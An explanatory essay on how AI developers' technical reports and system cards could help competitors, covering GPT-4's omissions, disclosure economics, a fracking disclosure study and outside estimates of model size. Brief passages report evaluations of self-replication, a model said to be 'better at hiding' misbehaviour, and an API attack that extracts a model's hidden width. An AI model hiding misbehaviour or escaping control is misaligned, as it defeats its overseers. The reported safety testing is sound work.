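# What AI Developers' Technical and Safety Documentation Reveals to Competitors

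## What developers publish about their models, and what GPT-4's report left out

Companies that train large AI models publish documents containing test scores, descriptions of the harm a model could do, accounts of the safeguards, and sometimes an explanation of how the engineers built it. Regulators, customers, researchers and journalists use these documents to judge whether a model is safe, but rival companies read them too. Frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable, often give this as a reason for leaving things out. They argue that full documentation would reveal their designs, data, methods and tests to competitors, and that they would lose their lead as a result.

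The best-known statement of that position dates from March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. OpenAI described in detail what the model could do but said almost nothing about how it was made.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A model's architecture is the way engineers arrange these parameters into layers, and nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer architecture. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training then uses more targeted material, such as worked examples, ratings of the model's answers by people or other models, and tasks with a checkable result. The best-known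 post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the figure at 3.14 × 10²³, alongside 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Those three numbers hang together by a simple rule, which also fits the other models in the same table:

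compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, the right-hand side is 3.15 × 10²³. Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can estimate the third, so a developer who wants to keep one secret has to withhold at least two.

### The kinds of document

A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well the model performs. Engineers write it, largely for other engineers.

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018 as a short, readable sheet on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta later argued for describing the whole system, on the grounds that risk arises from the data, the model and the product together. Names and formats still vary. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system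 cards, Google prefers the term "model card", and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes". Many of Meta's 22 system cards explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reasonably complain that this variation makes products hard to compare.

Developers also edit system cards after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

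A safety framework is a policy, covering many models, in which the developer commits in advance to test for certain dangerous abilities and to take certain precautions if it finds them. The framework therefore determines much of what goes into a card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests under the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment (roughly, the model working against its developers' intentions). A risk report gives the developer's overall assessment of the danger and the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to one from August 2026.

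The newest of these types of document is the training-data summary, which European Union law requires. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a form that gives the address of Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, the model's versioned name, any earlier model it depends on and the date it was put on the EU market before it describes the data. It is dated 23 July, a day before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model.

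### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became notorious for what it left out. In a short section on the report's scope, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4 and declined to give further details of its architecture or size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar". Three years earlier, the company had published nearly all of this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

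| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller versions | Nothing |
| Architecture | 96 layers, 96 attention heads, layer width of 12,288 | "Transformer-style" |
| Hardware | V100 chips on a Microsoft cluster | Nothing |
| Training compute | A chart of the total, with the method in an appendix | Nothing in absolute terms |
| Data | Five datasets, with the size and share of each | Publicly available data and licensed data |
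| Training method | Batch size, learning rate, 300 billion tokens | Next-token prediction, then RLHF |

The GPT-3 paper also left out some details. It reports that 60% of the training examples came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from pages OpenAI had collected by following links. But it lists two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2", without identifying the books. The paper does disclose that a filtering bug left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

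With GPT-4 OpenAI went to some trouble to publish results without the recipe. The company claimed that it could predict the model's final loss (its error in predicting the next token) before training finished, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants to fit. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was close to GPT-4's actual loss. But OpenAI rescaled the compute axis on the published graph so that GPT-4 sits at 1, and it did not publish the fitted constants. A rival could learn that the method works, which is useful, but not how much compute GPT-4 used or what loss the curve would predict for the rival's own run.

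OpenAI published a lot about GPT-4's behaviour. It reported dozens of exam results, including a score in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and a competitive-programming rating below the 5th percentile. It also reported that post-training had made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. The system card in the same document covers twelve areas of risk, from hallucination to weapons proliferation. More than 50 outside experts probed the model, and OpenAI printed dangerous answers from an early version beside the refusals that replaced them in the released version. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. OpenAI disclosed that these testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version.

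OpenAI broadly disclosed how GPT-4 behaved and withheld how it was built, with some exceptions. It described one part of the safety training in some detail: GPT-4 itself compared an answer with a written rubric and classified it, for example as a proper refusal or as forbidden content, and OpenAI used the classification as a reward during RLHF. OpenAI also disclosed that it had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in pre-training, and that it had left a benchmark called BIG-bench out of its results because parts of it had been included in the training data by accident. It could hardly have reported test scores without disclosing such facts, because a score means little to a reader who does not know whether the model had already seen the questions.

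### Sutskever's defence and the critics

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with the technology news site The Verge the day after the release. According to James Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever called both reasons, competition and safety, self-evident. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to produce and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. The GPT-4 report doesn't rank the two reasons, but Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became capable of greater harm.

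He was blunter about the company's earlier openness, saying, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become unbelievably potent. But he conflated open-sourcing a model with publishing details about it. Open-sourcing lets anyone download the model, run it and strip out its safeguards, while stating its parameter count or the source of its training text gives nobody the model. The potency argument is strong against open-sourcing but much weaker against publishing details, because the danger there is that they would help other people build something similar, which is close to the competitive argument again.

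Most critics objected on safety grounds. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data company, told Vincent that people cannot tell where a model will fail without some sense of what went into it, and said he would not trust a self-driving car trained without snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to make the decision as a business but thought it set a bad precedent, and asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest a fix when the model went wrong. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI had given some academic institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to the company applying them itself. She wanted independent third parties to have more say over what a company may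 keep secret. The co-founder of a German start-up mocked OpenAI, saying someone should ask whether it would "consider a name change" (Fortune, 2023).

Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But in January 2025, under pressure from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that he favoured publishing more of the company's research, in a session covered in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Leading developers' practice has changed less than his comment suggests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which outsiders can download.

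### Five reasons to withhold

OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report. A developer may have at least five reasons for withholding information, and we can distinguish them by which reader the developer is worried about. When the reason is competition, that reader is a company with the staff and computing hardware to use what it learns.

When developers withhold details over misuse or security concerns, they are worried about readers who would do harm. One outside tester asked GPT-4 to work on a home recipe for a dangerous chemical. When OpenAI published the exchange, it replaced the early model's answer with a note that the answer contained steps and a chemical scheme. The omission protects no trade secret, and safety readers lose very little, because OpenAI still reported in full that the early version complied and the released version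 refused.

Developers gather text from the web, much of it under copyright, so a list of sources could be used as evidence against them in court. Vincent asked whether legal liability was why OpenAI kept its training data secret. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that the company withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material. This exchange doesn't prove that OpenAI was worried about lawsuits, because a company worried only about competitors would have kept the same information secret.

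Test contamination is a different problem. Once questions and answers are public, a later model, possibly the developer's own, can be trained on them and score well from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected an earlier statement and disclosed that the company had trained the model on both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The reported score was still informative because it came from a semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained. The risk of contamination is a good reason to withhold test questions, but not results.

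Developers may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment, though they do not give this as a reason. The day after OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra, the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) added that the model "admits it is better at hiding". The headline did not mention that, according to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI did publish the unflattering material, so the case shows only that candour can bring bad publicity. A company that withheld such material to avoid it could cite competition instead, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason was the real one.

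### A system card from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long. (Anthropic has since released two further versions of both models, in September and November.) The company says the two names cover a single model. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that do not trigger its safety classifiers, the filters that catch risky requests, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on tasks that do. The change log even records a correction to the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark.

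Anthropic describes the model's training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. That is hardly more than OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. OpenAI listed much the same omissions for GPT-4 in March 2023.

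## How a disclosure turns into a competitive loss

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives competition as a reason for omitting the model's size, but does not explain what a competitor would have done with the number. A published detail harms the company that disclosed it only if someone at a rival reads it and the rival has the staff, money and computers to act on it. Acting on it must also save the rival time or money, and the rival must not have been about to learn the same thing some other way. Finally, the rival must use what it saved to take business from the discloser or shorten the discloser's lead.

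The chain from disclosure to competitive loss can break at any point. A university laboratory can read a complete recipe for a large training run but do nothing with it because it lacks the chips. A company that has the chips may save three months of work on its data but release its model no sooner, because it was waiting for a data centre to open. A rival that does release sooner may gain many customers but take them from a third company, so the discloser loses nothing.

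Accounting theorists include this last condition in their definition of proprietary information. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), Ronald Dye defined it as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows, meaning what its expected future income is worth today. This test is stricter than whether a company would rather keep the information private or whether a competitor would find it interesting.

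### Putting a price on it

A simple formula captures most of the chain:

competitive cost of disclosure = p × V × (T − A)

V is what a month of lead is worth to the discloser. T is the number of months the document would save a rival that had no other source. A is how many of those months the rival would have saved anyway, through leaks, hiring or its own research, so T − A is the rival's net gain in months. The last term, p, is the probability that the rival can and does act on what it reads.

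Suppose a developer's lead is worth $100 million a month, and a document would save its nearest rival three months, two of which the rival would have saved anyway through leaks and hiring. If the rival is certain to use the document, publishing it costs the developer $100 million, because only one month of the saving depends on publication. Counting all three months would overstate the cost at $300 million. If there is only an even chance that the rival can use the document, the expected cost is $50 million.

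The formula leaves out timing and rivals' reactions. A month's lead is worth more just before large customers sign long contracts than just after, and in models of technology races, rivals may change their effort once they know how far behind they are. Losses to several rivals don't simply add up, since a developer can lose the same customer only once. The formula also leaves out the benefits of publishing, such as customers' trust or outsiders finding mistakes.

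The term A is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what is happening inside other companies. A developer has a fair idea of what its own lead is worth. A developer arguing against disclosure will be tempted to set A at zero, which triples the estimated loss in the example.

Trade secret law assumes that A is usually well above zero, because it allows competitors to discover a secret independently or reverse engineer a product. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes the expectation behind this rule, which is that the time competitors need should roughly match the investment the invention took, giving the inventor a head start that eventually runs out. The paper notes that algorithms for decisions such as lending and hiring may be nearly impossible to reverse engineer, because their owners run them out of sight. Secrecy could therefore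 protect these owners for much longer than the law assumes.

They also require more than the formula does to justify secrecy. Competitors who copy an algorithm without having paid to develop it can undercut the company that did, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can discourage invention. But they regard secrecy as good for society only where the inventor could not otherwise recover the part of its investment that others can copy. An inventor may be able to recover it by being first to market, holding a patent, or having a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. A government agency that commissions an algorithm has often paid for the development in the contract. So even if a disclosure would cost a company $100 million, that alone doesn't show that the public should let it keep the secret. Some of its loss may be its customers' gain, from lower prices or from a rival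 that didn't have to repeat the same work.

### How buyers read silence

Companies also lose something by saying nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in which buyers treat silence as bad news. Suppose the quality of firms is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can reveal its quality truthfully and for free, or stay silent.

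If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 would reveal its quality. Buyers would then realise that the silent firms average only 0.25 and would pay that, so the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. The process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

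The prediction that firms will disclose everything depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must be able to trust what firms reveal, know that each firm has the information, notice when a firm withholds it, and value that firm less as a result. Disclosure must also be free, an assumption Robert Verrecchia dropped in 1983. In his model, which Christina Zhu describes in lecture slides, disclosing reduces the firm's value by a proprietary cost c, and the manager withholds any news below a threshold.

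The evenly spread case gives the threshold in one line. Call it t, and ignore investors' dislike of risk, which Verrecchia included. Silent firms lie between 0 and t, so buyers value them at t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 0.2, firms below 0.4 stay silent and buyers value each of them at 0.2.

| Quality of the firm | Value if it discloses | Value if it stays silent | What it does |
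|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Stays silent |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stays silent |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Discloses |

Buyers cannot tell the firm of quality 0.3 from the firm of quality 0.1, so they undervalue the first and overvalue the second. The firm of quality 0.3 stays silent only because disclosing would cost it more than being undervalued does. At c = 0.5 or above, no firm discloses anything and buyers again pay the average.

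Suppose a firm of quality 0.1 would lose nothing by disclosing. If buyers knew that, the firm could do no better than reveal its quality and sell for 0.1. If it falsely claims that rivals would profit from the information, and buyers believe it, it sells for 0.2, twice as much. A firm of quality 0.3 that would also lose nothing by disclosing has no reason to make this claim, because it can reveal its quality and sell for 0.3. The lower such a firm's quality, the more it gains from the false claim.

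Buyers would presumably catch on. Suppose they know that only a share q of firms has the real cost c, while the rest merely claim it, and let s be the price of a silent firm. Firms with no cost stay silent below s, and firms with a real cost stay silent below s + c. Setting s equal to the average quality of all the silent firms gives

s = c√q

If only a quarter of the firms have a real disclosure cost of 0.2, the price of a silent firm falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This hurts the honest firms, because those still silent sell for half as much as before, and those worth between 0.3 and 0.4 now disclose and bear the cost. But the price stays above zero as long as any firm has a real cost, so the worst firms still gain by pretending to have one. A company with a real secret therefore has a reason to want someone trustworthy to check such claims. The algebra shows only that the false excuse can be profitable,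 and evidence is needed to tell whether AI developers use it.

Firms can also hide poor results when buyers don't know which firms have measured their own quality. If buyers think only half of firms have done so, and the other half can't prove they haven't, then firms that measure below about 0.41 will stay silent even when disclosure is free. From the outside, a developer that never tested its model for some danger looks the same as one that ran the test and disliked the result. A list of the tests each developer ran would let outsiders tell them apart, and would usually reveal little that a rival could use.

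Verrecchia's 1983 model also simplifies by treating what the manager privately knows and what disclosure costs as separate. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) examines settings where the two rise together. A company with a training method that nobody else has discovered would fit, because outsiders know least about it and it has the most to lose by explaining the method. When a leading developer discloses little, that is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than the simplest model implies.

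The models also assign one cost to one piece of news, while a technical report contains hundreds of pieces. OpenAI listed the details it was withholding about GPT-4 and gave the same two reasons for all of them. Disclosing some items on such a list may have a high cost and disclosing others may have none, but a reader can't tell which from reasons given for the whole list.

### What happened when Pennsylvania published drillers' recipes

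The closest natural experiment comes from the gas industry. Operators extract gas from shale by fracking, which means pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock. The chemicals are a small part of the cost of a well, but the choice of chemicals can change its output dramatically. Operators kept their mixtures secret instead of patenting them. When states began to require disclosure because of worries about water pollution, companies objected that the rules would expose valuable trade secrets.

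Pennsylvania's case is useful because the state introduced its rule in two steps. From February 2011, operators had to report their chemicals to the state regulator, but competitors had little access to the reports. The online archive required a paid subscription and could run 18 months behind. Anyone who wanted the paper copies had to book an appointment weeks ahead and could see about 25 documents a day. In April 2012, the state made operators post the information on FracFocus, a public website. For *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) obtained the earlier reports through public-records requests and other means, and their assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing them in. This let the researchers see recipes that had been largely inaccessible to competitors at the time.

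Fetter and colleagues scored the chemical similarity of every pair of wells among the study's 4,862, or 11.8 million pairs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They then tested whether an operator's recipe was closer to a competitor's earlier one if the earlier one was already public when the operator fractured its well.

Visible recipes were more alike, but only slightly. With all of Fetter and colleagues' controls, two wells drilled by different operators scored 0.191 lower on similarity than two wells drilled by the same one, and visibility closed 0.013 of that gap, or about 7%. Even this small effect is uncertain. In a smaller set of pairs for which they could identify the contractors hired to do the fracturing, visible recipes were slightly less alike. In that set, two competing operators that used the same contractor had recipes 0.101 more alike, nearly eight times the effect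 of visibility in the larger sample. The two estimates come from different samples, and contractors may have used similar recipes for all their clients. Still, the size of the contractor effect suggests that a good deal of know-how was moving between competitors before the state published anything.

The results for output are larger. Fetter and colleagues measured how closely each well's recipe resembled other operators' recent recipes, giving more weight to operators with productive wells. They measured this separately for recipes that were public at the time and those that were not. Resemblance to the public recipes was associated with higher gas output, while resemblance to the hidden ones made no detectable difference. For an otherwise average well drilled by the operator Hunt in the north-east of the state, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of resemblance to public recipes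 raised predicted output over six months from 403 to 520 thousand cubic feet per foot, or 29%.

Fetter and colleagues do not claim that copying caused the increase. They find it puzzling that a good recipe should work only if it was public, because rock responds to a fluid in the same way whether or not the engineers have seen it used elsewhere. They suggest that this may be because the website also revealed where each well was. An operator who knew which kind of shale a recipe had worked in could adjust other choices that the data do not record. They report that the benefit appeared only when the copied wells were both public and in the same region, but the 2021 draft has a placeholder where the table for this result should be.

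The strongest evidence for the companies' complaint is a drop in experimentation. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as an experiment if its chemical mix did not fit any cluster among the 1,000 most recent wells. Experiments fell from 6.6% of wells before April 2012 to 3.8% afterwards. Among the most productive quarter of operators, they fell from 10.3% to 3.5%. These were also the operators whose experiments others copied most after the change. The share of other operators' wells that resembled one of their experiments rose from 0.06% to 0.64%.

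These numbers indicate the direction of the change more reliably than its size. The baseline covers only seven months, compared with 37 months afterwards, and the top quarter of operators ran only 11 experiments in that time. The data include no comparison group of operators that kept their secrets, so part of the decline may reflect an industry settling on recipes that worked. Experiments by the second most productive quarter of operators rose, from 2% of wells to 3%.

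Operators may also have experimented less because they could learn from others' results, rather than because they were losing an advantage. Covert and Sweeney's *Secrecy Rules and Exploratory Investment* models two firms that can each learn from the other's investments. More disclosure leads to more free-riding, since each firm is tempted to wait for the other to pay for exploration, while less disclosure leaves both with less information. A driller that stops experimenting because it can read other firms' results has gained from the disclosure rule, but in the data it looks the same as one that stopped because others were copying it.

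Fetter and colleagues did not measure how much money industry leaders lost, and they left open whether the rule did more good than harm overall. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), a digest of an earlier version of their study, went further than the evidence when it said that disclosure lets competitors "catch up to industry leaders". A copied recipe takes few customers directly from a driller, which sells its gas at roughly the market price whoever drills the next well, but an AI developer could lose customers much faster if a rival copied its method.

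In another respect the drillers were more exposed, because competitors could already look up how much gas each well produced. Once the website listed what had gone into each well, they could match recipes with results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave test results but withheld most of the training recipe. The fracking study therefore gives much more reason to worry about publishing a full training recipe than about publishing test results.

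### Four questions to ask of each item

Competitive harm varies so much from one disclosed item to the next that a claim of harm has to be judged item by item, starting with what a rival can do with the information. An operator can order the chemicals on a published list from a supplier, but nobody can train a model from a benchmark score. Other disclosures fall between these two, and a rival learns from them only that something is possible. For example, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. A competitor who learns this may no longer doubt whether to try, but still has nearly all the work to do.

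The loss depends on whether the rival could get the information some other way. The drillers shared contractors, and AI developers hire each other's staff, read the same papers and can query each other's released models. If one of these routes would soon yield the same information, A is close to T and publication does little competitive harm, however secret the information feels inside the company.

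A disclosure can lose its value to competitors over time. In the fracking study, output was most strongly linked to resemblance to public recipes from the previous 180 days, and the link weakened as Fetter and colleagues included wells up to two years old. When information loses value this way, a developer can reduce the competitive loss by publishing late. But late publication is less useful to safety readers if the model is already in use, because they need the information while people are relying on it.

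The cost formula leaves out what a safety reader loses without the item. In Pennsylvania, landowners knew from the names of the chemicals what to test their water for, and the names helped emergency crews respond to a spill. Fetter and colleagues observe that many such benefits would have been just as large if only a competent regulator had seen the information, although that would not have satisfied the public's right to know. For an AI model, too, the loss depends on who needs the item and what they would do with it. An outside researcher trying to reproduce a dangerous result may need the exact prompts, while a customer deciding whether to use the model may need only the failure rate and an honest account of how the developer measured it.

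## Architecture, model size and training compute

In 2025, researchers who score AI developers on transparency asked Google how much compute it had used in training. Google declined to say, and gave a more specific reason than OpenAI had for GPT-4. It wrote that FLOP figures and parameter counts together "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", given that the researchers were also asking about the architecture and training data. It added that outsiders could combine the numbers to work out more, which might expose trade secrets and security weaknesses.

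Google is right that rivals can combine the numbers. They can estimate the amount of training text from the compute and the parameter count, but that estimate may not be very useful to them.

### What a rival can calculate

The earlier rule that compute is about six times parameters times tokens comes from counting operations. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation for those models includes only the active parameters.

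Suppose a developer reports 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as AI21 Labs once did, and 10¹¹ active parameters. Then

tokens ≈ 6 × 10²³ / (6 × 10¹¹) = 10¹²

The rival now knows that the developer used about a trillion tokens, or ten per parameter. This ratio is probably the most useful result, because it reflects a choice between a bigger model and more data. A smaller model trained on more data costs less to run. OpenAI used only 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3. If a developer's ratio rose to 50, a rival could guess that the developer was trying to save on running costs.

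But the rival doesn't learn what the tokens were. They might be a trillion different tokens, or 250 billion used four times. The calculation also doesn't show how much of the text was computer code, how the developer filtered it, or what happened in post-training. Nor does it reveal the failed runs and small experiments that led the developer to its final design, work that a rival would very much like to skip.

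Final-run compute can even mislead a rival. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods, which it roughly estimates could achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A rival that saw only the two FLOP totals might have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back, when its spending on research compute, including experiments, was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

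### How GPT-4's design got out

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, model size and training compute in March 2023. On 20 June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Soumith Chintala of Meta supported his claim later that day, and Mikhail Parakhin, who led Bing at Microsoft, had hinted at the same thing the day before. So people at two other large companies seem to have known, though Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and may have had the information legitimately.

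A fuller account followed in July, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published a report based, it said, on many sources. Its details soon leaked on Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) listed about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, arranged as a mixture of experts, an architecture that sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. GPT-4 supposedly had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and used two at a time. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* repeats the remaining figures: 55 billion shared parameters, 13 trillion training tokens, 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days.

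These figures are at least consistent with each other. Two experts plus the shared parameters make 277 billion active parameters, and with 13 trillion tokens the rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would wrongly give 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times as much.) At a peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second each, 25,000 A100s would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days, so the run would have used about a third of the chips' theoretical capacity, which is plausible. The figures could still be wrong, since whoever compiled them could have calculated some from the others.

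The most valuable detail about GPT-4 was probably its use of a mixture of experts. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* argues that serving customers costs several times as much as training, and explains why a conventional model of this size would have been too slow. A conventional model must load every parameter from memory to produce each token. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, producing 33 tokens a second means moving about 67 terabytes a second, while a server with eight newer H100 chips can move about 27. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older A100s, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. Anyone who believed that GPT-4 had over a trillion parameters could deduce that it used only some of them for each token.

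SemiAnalysis concluded that OpenAI kept the architecture secret because what it had built was "replicable", and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and others to match it soon. If so, rivals had something to gain from the details. But publication in March would have given them the details less than four months early, so T − A in the cost formula was at most about four months for GPT-4's architecture, provided rivals believed the leak. They had some reason for doubt, because the reported number of experts went from Hotz's eight to sixteen within weeks, and an official figure would have reduced that doubt.

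Employees who change companies take their knowledge with them, even if nothing is published or leaked. The GPT-3 paper's first author, Tom Brown, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and redacting the paper could not have removed what he knew about building such models.

A small open-source project imitated the rumoured GPT-4 design within weeks of the leak. Its tool combined several specialised versions of a model. In August 2023 the programmer Simon Willison described it in *airoboros LMoE* (2023) as the first open-source implementation of the pattern he had seen. Copying the idea did not give the project the means to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters.

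### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI has estimated training compute for 33 models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It grades nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. None of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so secrecy keeps outsiders' estimates imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI published neither, so the estimate may be close to the leaked total only because it relies on the same leak. Other estimates are based on companies' remarks about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so Epoch AI estimated its compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

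When a developer has disclosed too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads the unknown model's compute off the curve. On models left out of the fit, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

One of the larger errors suggests a better argument for secrecy than Google's. The curve gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but DeepSeek had used only 1.0 × 10²⁴, so it had evidently trained more efficiently than the curve assumed. Outside estimates assume ordinary efficiency and therefore cannot show that a developer is unusually efficient, but an exact FLOP figure published with benchmark scores can. A rival that sees the gap learns that a better method exists and roughly how much compute it saves,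 though not what the method is. A developer with no such advantage reveals little by publishing the figure.

Researchers can also estimate a model's size from how many facts it can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. A model has to store facts such as the founding year of an obscure museum, because it can't work them out by reasoning, and storing them takes parameters. Among 93 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Applying this trend to GPT-5.5, a closed model, gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

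Elon Musk provided a check on this method when he told investors that xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That makes 3 trillion for each of the older models, compared with Li's estimates of 2.1 and 2.0 trillion. Li's line gives roughly 625 billion for the original GPT-4, with the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion just inside the upper limit. These estimates are low, but a rival that only wants the order of magnitude could get it from 1,400 short answers. The method is less accurate for cautious models. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the figure for Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

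In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates lower bounds on a model's size by testing how well it continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. He also suggests a commercial reason for hiding size that has little to do with rivals, which is that customers who knew it could estimate what the model costs to run and compare that with the price.

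### What paying customers could measure

A closed model's price, speed and factual knowledge only allow estimates, but in 2024 researchers found that they could obtain one part of its architecture, the hidden dimension or width, exactly. To choose the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 of them in GPT-4's case. It derives all these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is the hidden dimension. The scores can therefore vary independently in only as many ways as the list has entries.

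In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to measure the width of models behind OpenAI's paid interface. They collected scores for many random prompts and counted how many independent patterns appeared. The count stopped rising once they had more prompts than the width. The interface displayed only some scores but let customers adjust others, which was enough to reconstruct the rest.

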